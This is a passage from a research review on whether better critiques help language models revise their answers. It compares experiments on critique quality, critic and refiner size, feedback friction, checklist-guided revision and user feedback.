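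The assumption that unflagged answers stay as they are also needs checking. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, so it fixed at most a third of what it had found. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, which would be impossible if it had changed only the answers it had flagged. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it corrected at least a fifth of the errors it hadn't noticed, simply by answering again. Where this happens, the repair rate needs a second term:

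r = (flagged × fixed when flagged) + (not flagged × fixed anyway)

The breakage rate needs one too. The second term does not depend on a critique's advice, and it will be large whenever a second attempt helps by itself. An experimenter can remove it by keeping the first answer whenever the critic finds no fault.

With a checklist, the same accounting works for an essay or a summary. A critique repairs the items that change from unmet to met and breaks those that change from met to unmet.

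### What training and alignment would need

Even a perfect experiment on revisions would not show whether a model learns anything from them. To test this, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on revisions made with better critiques and the other on revisions made with worse ones, then compare their answers to new questions without critiques. A third copy, trained on revisions made without any critique, would show how much of the improvement comes from training on second attempts. A fourth, trained on the best of several fresh attempts, would show how much comes from extra computation.

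Kim and colleagues come close to the first comparison. They trained the same model on revisions made with critiques from different critics, keeping the pool of questions, the number of candidate revisions and the number of training pairs constant. They used only revisions that a judge who hadn't seen the critiques rated better than the first answers. This selection is sensible in practice, but it complicates the comparison because a poor critic's failed revisions never reach the training data. The gap between a good critic and a poor one may therefore look smaller after training than it did in the revisions themselves.

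Selection can also keep critiques that didn't help the revision. Jin and colleagues note that a correct revision doesn't show that the critique was responsible, so they also require a critique to be relevant and useful as guidance. Revising the same answer several times without the critique would be a more direct check, because it would show how often the error goes away anyway.

Evidence about alignment would need all of this and a measure of alignment that the researchers specify before they start. The measure should be independent of the training signal. If an LLM judge chose the training pairs, a higher score from that judge may only mean that the model has learned to produce what that judge scores highly, so blind human ratings or a separate test of behaviour would be more convincing. The researchers should also measure whatever the training might sacrifice, such as helpfulness when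 the aim is harmlessness. Showing that critique quality is the cause requires the copy trained with better critiques to be better aligned than the copy trained with worse ones, not just better aligned than the untrained model.

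## Does the same model revise better when it is given a better critique?

On average, a model revises better when it is given a better critique, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how bad the other critique was. Five experiments from 2022 to late 2026 come close to the ideal test because they change the critique and keep the revising model the same. But they differ in what counts as a better critique, which limits what each can prove.

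### Critiques scored before the revision

In a 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues used the 100 questions on which they had tested MetaCritique. For each question, two models drawn at random from a pool of eight had criticised the same answer, and GPT-4 revised the answer once with each critique. Human raters preferred the revision made with the critique that had the higher MetaCritique F1 score on 51 questions and the other revision on 27, with 22 ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, the split was 48 to 30, also with 22 ties.

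If the choice of critique made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 27 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 48 to 30 about 5% of the time, so the human result is fairly solid and GPT-4's is borderline. Both probably understate the effect a little, because each critique got only one revision and some comparisons came down to chance.

Sun and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the better critique. Each entry in the table gives, in order, the number of questions on which the chosen critique led to the preferred revision, the number of ties, and the number on which the rejected critique led to it.

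| Method of choosing the better critique | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 51 / 22 / 27 | 48 / 22 / 30 |
| Precision only | 49 / 22 / 29 | 46 / 23 / 31 |
| Recall only | 47 / 24 / 29 | 42 / 26 / 32 |
| F1, with weaker open models doing the checking | 42 / 22 / 36 | 40 / 22 / 38 |
| GPT-4 picks one of the two | 29 / 21 / 50 | 44 / 23 / 33 |
| GPT-4 rates each out of seven | 24 / 29 / 47 | 44 / 27 / 29 |

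Precision alone or recall alone worked nearly as well as the two combined, and with only 100 questions the small differences between them mean little. Most of the advantage disappeared when weaker models did the checking. Those models' F1 scores for model-written critiques still had a correlation of 0.709 with the scores from the students' labels, so a critique score can correlate fairly well with such labels and be of little use for choosing critiques.

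In the last two rows, where GPT-4 rated the critiques out of seven, GPT-4 and human raters disagree about which revisions are better. GPT-4 preferred the revisions from the critiques it had rated higher by 44 to 29, while human raters preferred those from the lower-rated critiques by 47 to 24. GPT-4's judgements alone would suggest that a plain rating chooses critiques about as well as MetaCritique does, but by human judgement it did worse than choosing at random.

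This is hard to explain fully. When GPT-4 picked one of the two critiques, its choice agreed with the students' labels on 55% of pairs, which is close to chance and should have led to a roughly even split between revisions. GPT-4 may tend to choose a certain kind of critique, perhaps a more elaborate one, and also the revisions that such critiques produce, while people don't. The evidence for MetaCritique therefore comes from the human column.

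Human raters replaced GPT-4 in only one role in this experiment. GPT-4 still made the revisions and carried out every step of MetaCritique, including writing the references. A critique therefore scores well if it agrees with GPT-4's answer and raises the points GPT-4 would have raised. Such critiques may be unusually easy for GPT-4 to use when revising. Another model might benefit less from them, and on questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, the higher-scoring critique could be the more misleading one.

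The experiment also lacks a revision made without any critique, so it can't distinguish a good critique that helps from a bad one that does damage. For example, GPT-4 was told to follow every point, so the critique that approved the wrong answer about Kevin and Nick might well have led it to keep that answer. A rival critique would then win just by not misleading GPT-4, even if GPT-4 could have found the right option without help.

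Saunders and colleagues had included that missing comparison two years earlier. Their refiner rewrote summaries with and without a critique, and human raters compared the results with the original summaries. To get better critiques, they had the model write several for the same summary and keep the one with the highest helpfulness score. This score came from asking the model whether a critique was valid and helpful, and measuring how much probability it gave to "Yes" rather than "No":

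helpfulness = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This design is cleaner in one respect than the 2024 one. A single critic wrote all the critiques, so they differed less in style than critiques from two different models, and the model scored them before anyone had seen a revision.

Revising with an unselected critique gave no clear advantage over revising without one. Critique-based revisions were better only when the model chose the best of several critiques, and they seemed to improve further as it had more to choose from. The results were noisy, so this trend is at most suggestive. Only the larger models gained much from revising, with or without a critique. When small models had to revise rather than keep the original summary, their critique-based revisions were exceptionally bad.

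Writing many critiques and choosing among them takes computation that a developer could use in other ways. With roughly the same amount of computation, having the model write eight new summaries and keep the one it rated best worked about as well as revising with a selected critique. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work better than either. Saunders and colleagues were mildly surprised that revising with critiques did as well as writing new summaries, since a revision sometimes starts from a poor answer. They speculated that a mixture of new attempts and revisions would be best with enough computation.

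These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are from the GPT-3 generation. Much smaller models can probably benefit from revision today, since a 2025 open model with 8 billion parameters improves its writing slightly when it revises, even without a critique.

### Critiques chosen by their results

Jin and colleagues used Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, as the critic and Phi-4, which is almost four times as large, as the refiner. One of their tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. For each question, Phi-4 wrote up to 16 separate answers, Phi-4-mini criticised each one, and Phi-4 revised it.

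They then took one critique from that set and reused it with every answer to the same question. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if one existed. The "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and a third condition used a critique picked at random. The scores below are the percentages of questions with at least one right final answer.

| Condition | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries | 16 tries |
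|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, no critique | 50.5 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Each answer's own critique | 52.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Best critique, reused | 51.5 | 66.2 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Random critique, reused | 52.0 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| Worst critique, reused | 51.5 | 61.1 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

At 16 tries, the best critiques led to 18 more solved questions than the worst. Jin and colleagues conclude that critique quality matters and that a good critique of one answer also helps with others, perhaps because it points to a common error or a condition the model tends to overlook. Both conclusions are plausible, but the study's design makes them look better supported than they are.

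#### The choice of "best"

Choosing a critique because it led to a right answer comes close to making the claim true by definition. The test partly avoids this problem because 15 of the 16 answers played no part in the choice. But the count still includes the remaining answer, on which the critique had already succeeded. Since a question counts as solved if one of the 16 answers is right, repeating that one success would be enough.

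The choice also lets knowledge of the correct answer influence the experiment. A weak critic that guesses will sometimes name the right option, and quite possibly will do so in at least one of 16 critiques of a question. Someone who knows the right answer can then pick out that critique and give it to the refiner 16 times. The critique would carry over well to the other answers, but only because it contains the solution.

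Both problems are easy to fix. The researchers could choose the critique using eight of the answers and test it on the other eight, after removing any statement of the right option.

#### The meaning of 16 tries

The scores at 16 tries count every question for which at least one of the 16 answers is right. A user would benefit only if someone could recognise the right answer, which is a lot to assume in a study of how to supervise a model on problems too hard for its supervisor.

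Varied answers also raise the score on this measure. Each GPQA question has four options, so 16 random picks would include the right one at least once on about 99% of questions, since (3/4)¹⁶ is about 0.01, and that is higher than any score in the table. A critique can therefore raise the score by getting the refiner to change its answer, whether or not it points toward the right one. With a single try, where variety can't help, critiques raised the score by no more than 1.5 points, or about three questions.

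A revision also takes more computation than a new answer, because the larger model has to write twice. When the larger model wrote the same number of answers with and without critiques, the critiques helped on this benchmark only at the largest budget. With eight tries, each with its own critique, it wrote 16 answers per question and solved 86.4%, compared with 83.8% for 16 new answers without critiques, though this count leaves out the smaller model's work. Four tries with critiques solved 77.3%, compared with 81.3% for eight new answers, and critiques were further behind with one or two tries.

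Jin and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter critic and an 8-billion-parameter refiner, both of which reason at length before answering, on 60 competition maths problems. Critiques raised the single-try score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Generating two new answers without critiques scored 81.7%, but again, reaching that score requires knowing which of the two is right.

#### A puzzle in the instruction-following results

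Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check. With one try, there is only one critique to choose from, so best, random and worst should be the same critique of the same answer, and their scores should differ only by chance. The three scores are within half a point of one another on GPQA, but on IFEval they are 73.8% for best, 71.3% for random and 68.3% for worst.

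If the researchers followed their written procedure, rerunning the same process can change the score by 5.5 points. At 16 tries, IFEval scores with the best and worst critiques differ by only 3 points, so the whole effect could be noise.

The three one-try scores are probably averages over 16 revisions, because none of them corresponds to a whole number of prompts (73.81% of 541 is 399.3), whereas the scores at 16 tries all do. If the researchers also chose the critique from all 16, much of the 5.5-point gap could be a real effect. The one-try scores would then be the most useful numbers in the study, because they would show how often a single revision succeeds with a better or worse critique. Confirming this would require the raw results.

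On either reading, the worst critiques did better than no critique. Revisions made with them scored 68.3% at one try, compared with 61.6% for a new answer. That is more than half of the best critiques' advantage over a new answer, even though these critiques were picked for having done harm. But the comparison is with a new answer, not with a revision made without a critique. Many IFEval instructions concern things like length and format, which a model could often fix by rereading its own answer. Some of the gain probably comes from that second look, but the experiment can't show how much.

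### Matching and mismatched critiques

Kim and colleagues included controls that the other studies lack. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer a set of writing tasks and then revise those answers under four conditions. The first answers, instructions, settings and scoring model were the same in all four, and they kept every revision, including those that made the text worse.

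The answers averaged 72.33 out of 100 before revision. Revision raised the average by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a general request for improvement, 0.55 with a critique of a different answer and 2.78 with a critique of the answer itself.

The mismatched critiques are the most informative of these controls. The researchers shuffled their trained critic's output so that every answer received a critique meant for another one. A birthday poem, for example, might receive advice on the mentor in a martial-arts story. Both conditions used the same set of critiques, so length, tone and level of detail were the same overall.

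The matching critiques beat the mismatched ones by 2.23 points and the general request, the strongest control, by 1.77. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but in their main results on the same benchmark, scores for three sets of answers from one model had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the noise is similar here, the advantage of the matching critiques is far too large to be chance. The 0.42-point loss from mismatched critiques compared with no critique may well be real too, but the 0.04-point difference between a general request and no critique is too small to distinguish from noise.

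The loss is small partly because Kim and colleagues told the refiner to use the critique as guidance and stay faithful to the original task, whereas Sun and colleagues had told theirs to act on every point. A refiner that is free to ignore mismatched advice, such as advice about a martial-arts mentor, will mostly do so, and it keeps about half the gain it would have made revising by itself. The same critiques could do much more damage under Sun and colleagues' 2024 instructions.

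This is the clearest evidence of the five that the content of a critique causes better revisions. But it compares relevant critiques with ones unrelated to the answer, so it doesn't show that a good critique beats a fairly good one. The critic had also trained with the refiner, Qwen3-8B, so its advice probably suited that model better than most critiques would. And although the matching critiques nearly tripled the gain from a second attempt, the increase was less than two points on a 100-point scale.

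### Expert critiques and expert votes

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) at Microsoft tested a smaller difference on professional work. Their 411 finance professionals compared three AI-written answers to each of several hundred questions about listed companies. They voted for the best answer and wrote what they liked about it and what they would change. For the 50 questions with the strongest agreement, a language model then produced two revisions of the winning answer, one using the experts' written critiques and the other using their votes.

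Another 100 professionals rated the original and the two revisions out of 10 without knowing which was which. The original averaged 6.87, the critique-based revision 7.33 and the vote-based revision 7.29. Both revisions were clearly better than the original, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70).

Ling and colleagues had expected the written critiques to work better than the votes, since critiques contain the experts' reasons as well as their preferences. The result counts against critiques more than the word "votes" suggests, because the vote-based instructions for a winning answer were in effect a general request for improvement. They asked the model to find places where industry standards, best practice or other outside knowledge could strengthen the text, and to leave the strong parts alone. The votes added only the information that this answer had won.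 Requests of this kind added very little in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but here one did as well as the advice of several experts.

This has several possible explanations. Many of the critiques contained little. Their suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or at most five words long. The answers had already beaten two rivals, so they had fewer faults to correct. A general request may also help more when the refiner has learned the conventions of the field, because it can then add a table to a brief on profit margins without being told to.

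The two sets of instructions also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the experts' knowledge. The critique-based version told the model to keep everything the experts had praised and not to restructure the text unless they had asked for it. In one case, the critique-based revision kept most of the padding in a 1,643-word answer, while the vote-based revision cut the answer to a focused 478 words. The cut was clearly an improvement, but it broke the rule, given in both sets of instructions, to stay within 20% of the original length. So the comparison is between two whole procedures that differ in more than the critiques.

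The critiques may still have helped. The reported p-value implies that the true difference between the two revisions could plausibly be about 0.2 points larger or smaller than the one measured, so expert critiques might account for up to about half of the 0.46-point improvement over the original. The critique-based revision also had the highest average rating on 22 questions, compared with 10 for the vote-based revision and 18 for the original. However, each question had only about ten ratings, so some of those wins are due to chance.

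In the paper's worked example, the experts' advice did seem to help. The question was about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years, and all nine experts had chosen the same answer. They praised its table, and one asked for the most recent figures to come first. The new raters gave the original answer 5.7, the critique-based revision 8.3 and the vote-based revision 7.8, so most of the improvement came without the written advice.

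Both kinds of revision helped weak answers most. Scores rose by up to 4 points on questions with the weakest original answers, but fell by 2.2 on average when the original was rated 9 or 10. Some of this is regression to the mean, because an unusually high score from ten raters is probably due in part to a little luck, and any other version of the answer will tend to score lower. Still, the pattern suggests that the average gain depends as much on the original answers as on the critiques.

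### Where critique quality makes a difference

The five experiments use such different tasks and measures that averaging their results would be meaningless. Still, the results are reasonably consistent with each other if improving a critique helps most when the critique is poor. The clearest effects come from comparisons in which the worse critique was useless or misleading. When both critiques were sensible, the differences were small or uncertain, as with the finance professionals. Kim and colleagues also found that critiques from larger critics were rated higher for quality but barely improved the revisions.

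A capable refiner would produce this pattern because it can find many of the faults in its own answer on a second look. A competent critique mostly repeats what the refiner would have found anyway, and a slightly better one adds only a few points. But a misleading critique can cause changes the refiner would never have made. If this is right, a developer would gain more from discarding bad critiques than from making good ones excellent. It would also explain why Saunders and colleagues saw a benefit only after choosing among several critiques, though their critic may simply have written few good ones.

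This is an interpretation, and the evidence for the flat part of the curve is weaker than the evidence for the steep part. The Microsoft study could have missed a moderate effect, and a refiner facing problems far beyond its ability might benefit greatly from a small improvement in the critique. To test this interpretation, researchers would have to write critiques of the same answer at four or five levels of quality, changing one point at a time, and include revisions made with no critique. They would then know at which level a critique starts to help and whether the gains level off after that.

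The evidence supports the 2024 claim, with qualifications. Kim and colleagues' controls provide strong evidence that better critiques can cause better revisions. The narrower claim that MetaCritique can identify those critiques still depends on 100 questions and one refiner, which also supplied the standard for judging the critiques.

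## Does a stronger critic help, or does the revising model set the limit?

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues changed the sizes of the generator, the critic and the refiner one at a time, and found that the critic's size made the least difference. Although larger language models usually give better answers, the larger critics for the most part didn't write much better critiques, so this result isn't strong evidence against the claim that better critiques give better revisions.

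### Changing one model at a time

The main experiment used six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 32B parameters. In each test, the 32B model did two of the three jobs and each of the six models took a turn at the third. The researchers repeated the experiment with four Gemma 3 models, from 1B to 27B. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the size of one model changed, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second. The gaps are in percentage points, except in the last row, where they are differences in GPT-4's ratings of how well a sentence fitted its story.

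| Task | Generator | Critic | Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Filling a gap in a story | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

Changing the critic's size affected the score least in all ten comparisons. With Qwen3, the refiner's size always had the largest effect. On the programming task, it changed the score by 50 points, while the critic's size changed it by 4. With Gemma, however, the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of the five tasks, so the evidence that the critic's size matters least is more consistent than the evidence that the refiner's matters most.

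The gaps between the best and worst refiners also overstate the benefit of a large refiner, because part of each gap comes from small refiners making good answers worse. Of the 30 combinations of task and Qwen3 refiner, 12 scored below the 32B generator's first answers. None of those 12 used a refiner larger than 8B, and the 0.6B refiner lowered scores on every task. Few developers would ask a model to rewrite the work of another model fifty times its size. They would care more about how much the 32B model improves its own answers, which these gaps don't measure.

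To see how small refiners fail, the researchers read 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner made an answer worse while the 32B refiner, using the same critique, did better. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the small refiner usually changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply the advice. In the other 9, it followed bad advice that the 32B refiner ignored.

This result shows that a sound critique isn't enough if the refiner can't make a limited change. We can't conclude from it that bad critiques are fairly harmless, because most of the critiques were probably sound and the selection left out every case in which a bad critique misled both refiners.

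Even the smallest critic, a 0.6B model, raised scores compared with revising without a critique. The gains were about 10 points on meeting plans, 5 on news summaries, 8 on logic puzzles, 9 to 11 on programs and 4 on the story task. These gains are much larger than the 1.81 points out of 100 that Kim and colleagues' trained critic added on writing tasks. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a clash in a timetable is easier to point out and correct than a dull story. However, each figure is an average over six generators or six refiners, so the gain for a 32B model revising its own work could be larger or smaller.

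### Larger critics, similar critiques

If larger critics don't lead to better revisions, their critiques may be no better, or refiners may fail to benefit from better critiques. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of both.

Samples of critiques were rated by hand from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that nothing in the critique was misleading. On the logic puzzles, 70% of the 32B critic's critiques and 64% of the 0.6B critic's scored at least 3. These percentages imply a sample of 50 from each critic, so the difference is three critiques. The true gap could easily be zero, or as large as 20 percentage points.

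The larger critic found more faults. Its critique of the San Francisco plan scored 5, while the smaller critic's, which missed Nancy's early meeting, scored 4. A count of non-misleading critiques doesn't show this difference because it includes both. But refiners often failed to improve their answers using information like the extra fault the larger critic found.

The design may have narrowed the gap between critics. The researchers left out the hardest problems, limiting the meeting plans to five people and the puzzles to ten cells. They gave every critic worked examples to imitate and capped its output at 700 tokens, which left a large model little room to work through a puzzle before commenting on it. With harder problems and a higher token limit, the 32B critic might have been clearly better.

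So the study is good evidence that developers can save money on the critic in tasks like these. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of critique quality, because hardly any of its comparisons were between a good critique and a much better one.

### When larger critics do write better critiques

Kim and colleagues measured critique quality as well as critic size, using 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of stories, reports and other long texts. One LLM judge rated each critique's standalone quality, and another rated adherence, or how fully the revision followed the critique's advice. The benchmark's own judge scored the answers. The table shows how much each rating changed, on a 10-point scale, when a larger model replaced a smaller one.

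| Change | Critique quality | Adherence | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from 8B to 32B, refiner Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic from 8B to 32B, refiner Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic from 8B to 32B, refiner Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic from 8B to 70B, refiner Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic from 8B to 70B, refiner Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
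| Qwen3 refiner from 4B to 32B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3 refiner from 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama refiner from 3B to 70B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama refiner from 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics wrote slightly better critiques, but the answers improved by at most 0.15 points. Larger revising models improved the answers by two to four times that much. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that revises the answer.

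The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers support the value of better critiques more than they first appear to. Critiques of any kind do little for these writing tasks. The trained critic's gain of 1.81 points is only 0.18 on this scale. Replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one raised the score of the same refiner, Qwen3-8B, by 0.09, half as much.

The larger critics also wrote only slightly better critiques, so we would expect only small improvements in the answers. Across the five comparisons, the largest gain in critique quality came with the largest improvement in the answers, and the smallest gain with the smallest improvement. On average, answers improved by about 0.4 points for each extra point of critique quality. Five comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they don't suggest that critique quality is irrelevant.

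The benefit of a larger refiner is probably overstated. Kim and colleagues measured improvement from the smaller model's first answer, so their figures include any gains the larger refiner could have made without a critique. A 70B model rewriting a 3B model's story, for example, would probably improve it without one.

Showing that larger refiners make better use of critiques would require showing that they gain more over the no-critique baseline than smaller ones do. Kim and colleagues didn't run the larger refiners without a critique here. Yang and colleagues ran all six of theirs that way, but they report only the average gain. The adherence ratings do suggest that larger refiners carry out more of the advice, but not that they benefit more from it.

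#### Advice beyond the refiner's reach

A small refiner sometimes carries out less of a larger critic's advice than of a smaller critic's, as the two negative numbers in the adherence column show. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the characters and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the refiner, Qwen3-8B, made most of those changes. The 32B critic proposed a redesign that tied together the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique scored higher for quality, 9.00 against 8.33, but the same refiner adopted only isolated pieces, and adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50.

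In another example, the larger critic's feedback was that a report on quantum computing should cite named recent studies. The refiner had no way to look any up, so it added citations with little to support them. A person might have given the same feedback, and it would have been good advice for a writer who could search the literature.

The researchers picked these examples because the better critique had led to lower adherence, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. On average, this refiner's adherence fell by only 0.22 points, and its answers still improved slightly more with the larger critic. Carrying out part of an ambitious suggestion may help as much as carrying out all of a modest one. The fit between critic and refiner can matter more than the critic's size. An 8B critic trained for Qwen3-8B improved that model's answers by 2.78 points out of 100, compared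 with 1.49 for an untrained 120B critic.

### Can models use feedback that is known to be good?

If refiners don't use good feedback, improving the critic won't help much. Jiang and colleagues tested this using GPT-4.1 mini as the critic and giving it the answer key. The refiners were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7, one of which reasons at length before answering. After each wrong answer, the refiner saw all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then tried again, up to ten times.

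The refiners improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared them with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below this target on AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. The researchers call this shortfall feedback friction.

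The quality of the feedback still made a large difference. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, compared with about 47% and 86% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, that is eight more of the 30 problems solved. Changing what the critic wrote for the same refiner had a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues or Kim and colleagues got from changing the critic's size. A stronger reasoning model, o4-mini, gave feedback of about the same quality, perhaps because a critic that already has the solution doesn't need to be good at finding it.

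Maverick's 86% on GPQA is the clearest evidence of friction. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would be right by the fourth try at the latest, even without any knowledge of science. Maverick still got about one question in seven wrong after ten tries. The researchers noticed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options, including ones that had already been rejected.

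In one test, discarding repeated mistakes raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and other questions, but accuracy stayed below the target. The researchers had the refiner write 25 answers per round, removed any that repeated an earlier mistake, and picked one of the rest at random. Simply making the model's output more random did very little.

#### What counts as resistance

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the revising model. They had o4-mini classify the problems that the Claude models still hadn't solved, and it labeled 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and model, as feedback resistance. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

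But the "resistance" category covers any failure to incorporate feedback properly, so a model that can't do the maths even with good advice is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't use the advice. On AIME, all the remaining errors fell into this category, though many of the problems may just have been too hard. The label is a little misleading because it suggests unwillingness where the cause may be a lack of ability.

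Sometimes the refiner may have been right to resist the critique. The paper illustrates resistance with a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini, which had a different crop as the correct answer, advised it to review the historical timeline, but Scout chose wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's breeding of high-yielding wheat in Mexico, so this looks more like an error in the benchmark than resistance to feedback.

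Models' confidence explains some of their resistance to feedback. Jiang and colleagues estimated confidence by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question varied in meaning, and models improved less on questions where their answers varied little. A simpler measure, the average probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, didn't predict improvement. When asked, the models said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their minds, but many of them then repeated the mistake.

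### Near-perfect revisions from a checklist

RefineBench's results seem to contradict all this. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on its 1,000 problems, allowing each model a first answer and up to four revisions. An answer passed only if it met every item on the problem's checklist. In the unaided condition, the model could revise or stop, without being told what was wrong. In the guided condition, it received a list of the items it had failed.

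Unaided revision barely improved scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest scorer without guidance, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell about 0.1 points from 8.1%. With guidance, Gemini reached 94.7%, DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. These models clearly weren't at the limit of their ability when they revised alone, since they could fix most of their faults but needed guidance to find them.

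Smaller models had both problems. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1% with guidance, so most of its answers were still incomplete even when it had a perfect list of faults. But larger models didn't always score higher. The 405B version of Llama 3.1 finished at 64.9%, behind the 70B version at 69.7%. GPT-5 wrote the second-best first answers of all 34 models but reached only 79.0% with guidance, while Qwen2.5-72B started at 8.5% and reached 88.1%.

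Lee and colleagues also gave models the whole checklist without marking the items their answers had failed. This separates the effect of knowing what a good answer needs from the effect of knowing what is missing.

| Information given to the refiner | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| None (fifth turn) | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist (fifth turn) | 75.8% | 48.2% |
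| The failed items (fifth turn) | 94.7% | 69.7% |

About two thirds of the benefit came from just having the checklist. The rest came from being told which items to work on, and perhaps from the instructions, since models given the failed items could no longer stop early. When models were given only half of the items, they addressed those and made little progress on the others.

#### Why the two studies disagree

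The main difference is what the feedback contained. In RefineBench, a program turned each failed question, such as "Does the response accurately…?", into an instruction beginning "The response should accurately…". The revision was then graded against the same checklist, so the refiner had in effect received part of the marking scheme, and much of its remaining work was to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues instead removed the final answer from the feedback, so the refiner still had to solve the problem.

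The San Francisco plan shows the difference. A critic could write any of these:

- The plan is wrong.
- Ronald's meeting is too short, and Nancy's is at the wrong time.
- The plan should give Ronald 75 minutes and start Nancy's meeting no earlier than 11:15.

Jiang and colleagues' short feedback is like the first note, and their full feedback is mostly like the second. RefineBench's feedback is closer to the third, which leaves only the rescheduling to do, though some of its checklist items reveal less. One statistics problem asks whether each of six statements is true or false, and a checklist item requires the response to get all six right. When turned into feedback, this item reveals that at least one answer is wrong but not which one.

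So a model can be nearly perfect at carrying out specific requests and still get stuck when a critique leaves the hard part to the refiner. More important for the 2024 claim, the same refiner did far better in both studies when it received more informative feedback. The critics in these studies were useful because they had information that the refiner lacked. A larger critic without such information may notice little that the refiner would have missed. A developer might therefore gain more by giving a small critic test results or a reference answer than by replacing it with a large one.

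The exact scores matter less, because the models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier.

### Do weaker models gain more from feedback?

Users also have information that a model lacks, because they know what they wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether models can use it. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each, in four different ways. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its inactivity condition, so it would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote simulated user feedback at three levels of detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without the feedback.

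| Feedback | Errors fixed by the large refiner | Errors fixed by the small refiner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each step towards more specific feedback helped both models, which supports the explanation for the difference between RefineBench and feedback friction. It also shows that the small model gained far more, 31.6 points compared with 9.3. (The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model without and with full feedback, but the gain is similar.)

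The pattern was the same with feedback from 1,000 real conversations, where the large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because an LLM judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint, and it agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test is also biased towards revisions made with feedback, since a model that never saw the complaint could improve the answer in other ways and get no credit.

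In Kim and colleagues' comparison, larger refiners improved more. The two results are compatible because the studies measure improvement from different baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues subtract what the same model achieves without feedback, while Kim and colleagues subtract only the score of the first answer. Every answer in the planted-error test began with its error, so by Kim and colleagues' method the large model would have improved more on the same data, by 95.6 points compared with 80.8 for the small one.

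The large model also had less left to gain, because it fixed most of the errors unaided. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining errors that feedback removed:

(fixed with feedback − fixed without) / (100 − fixed without)

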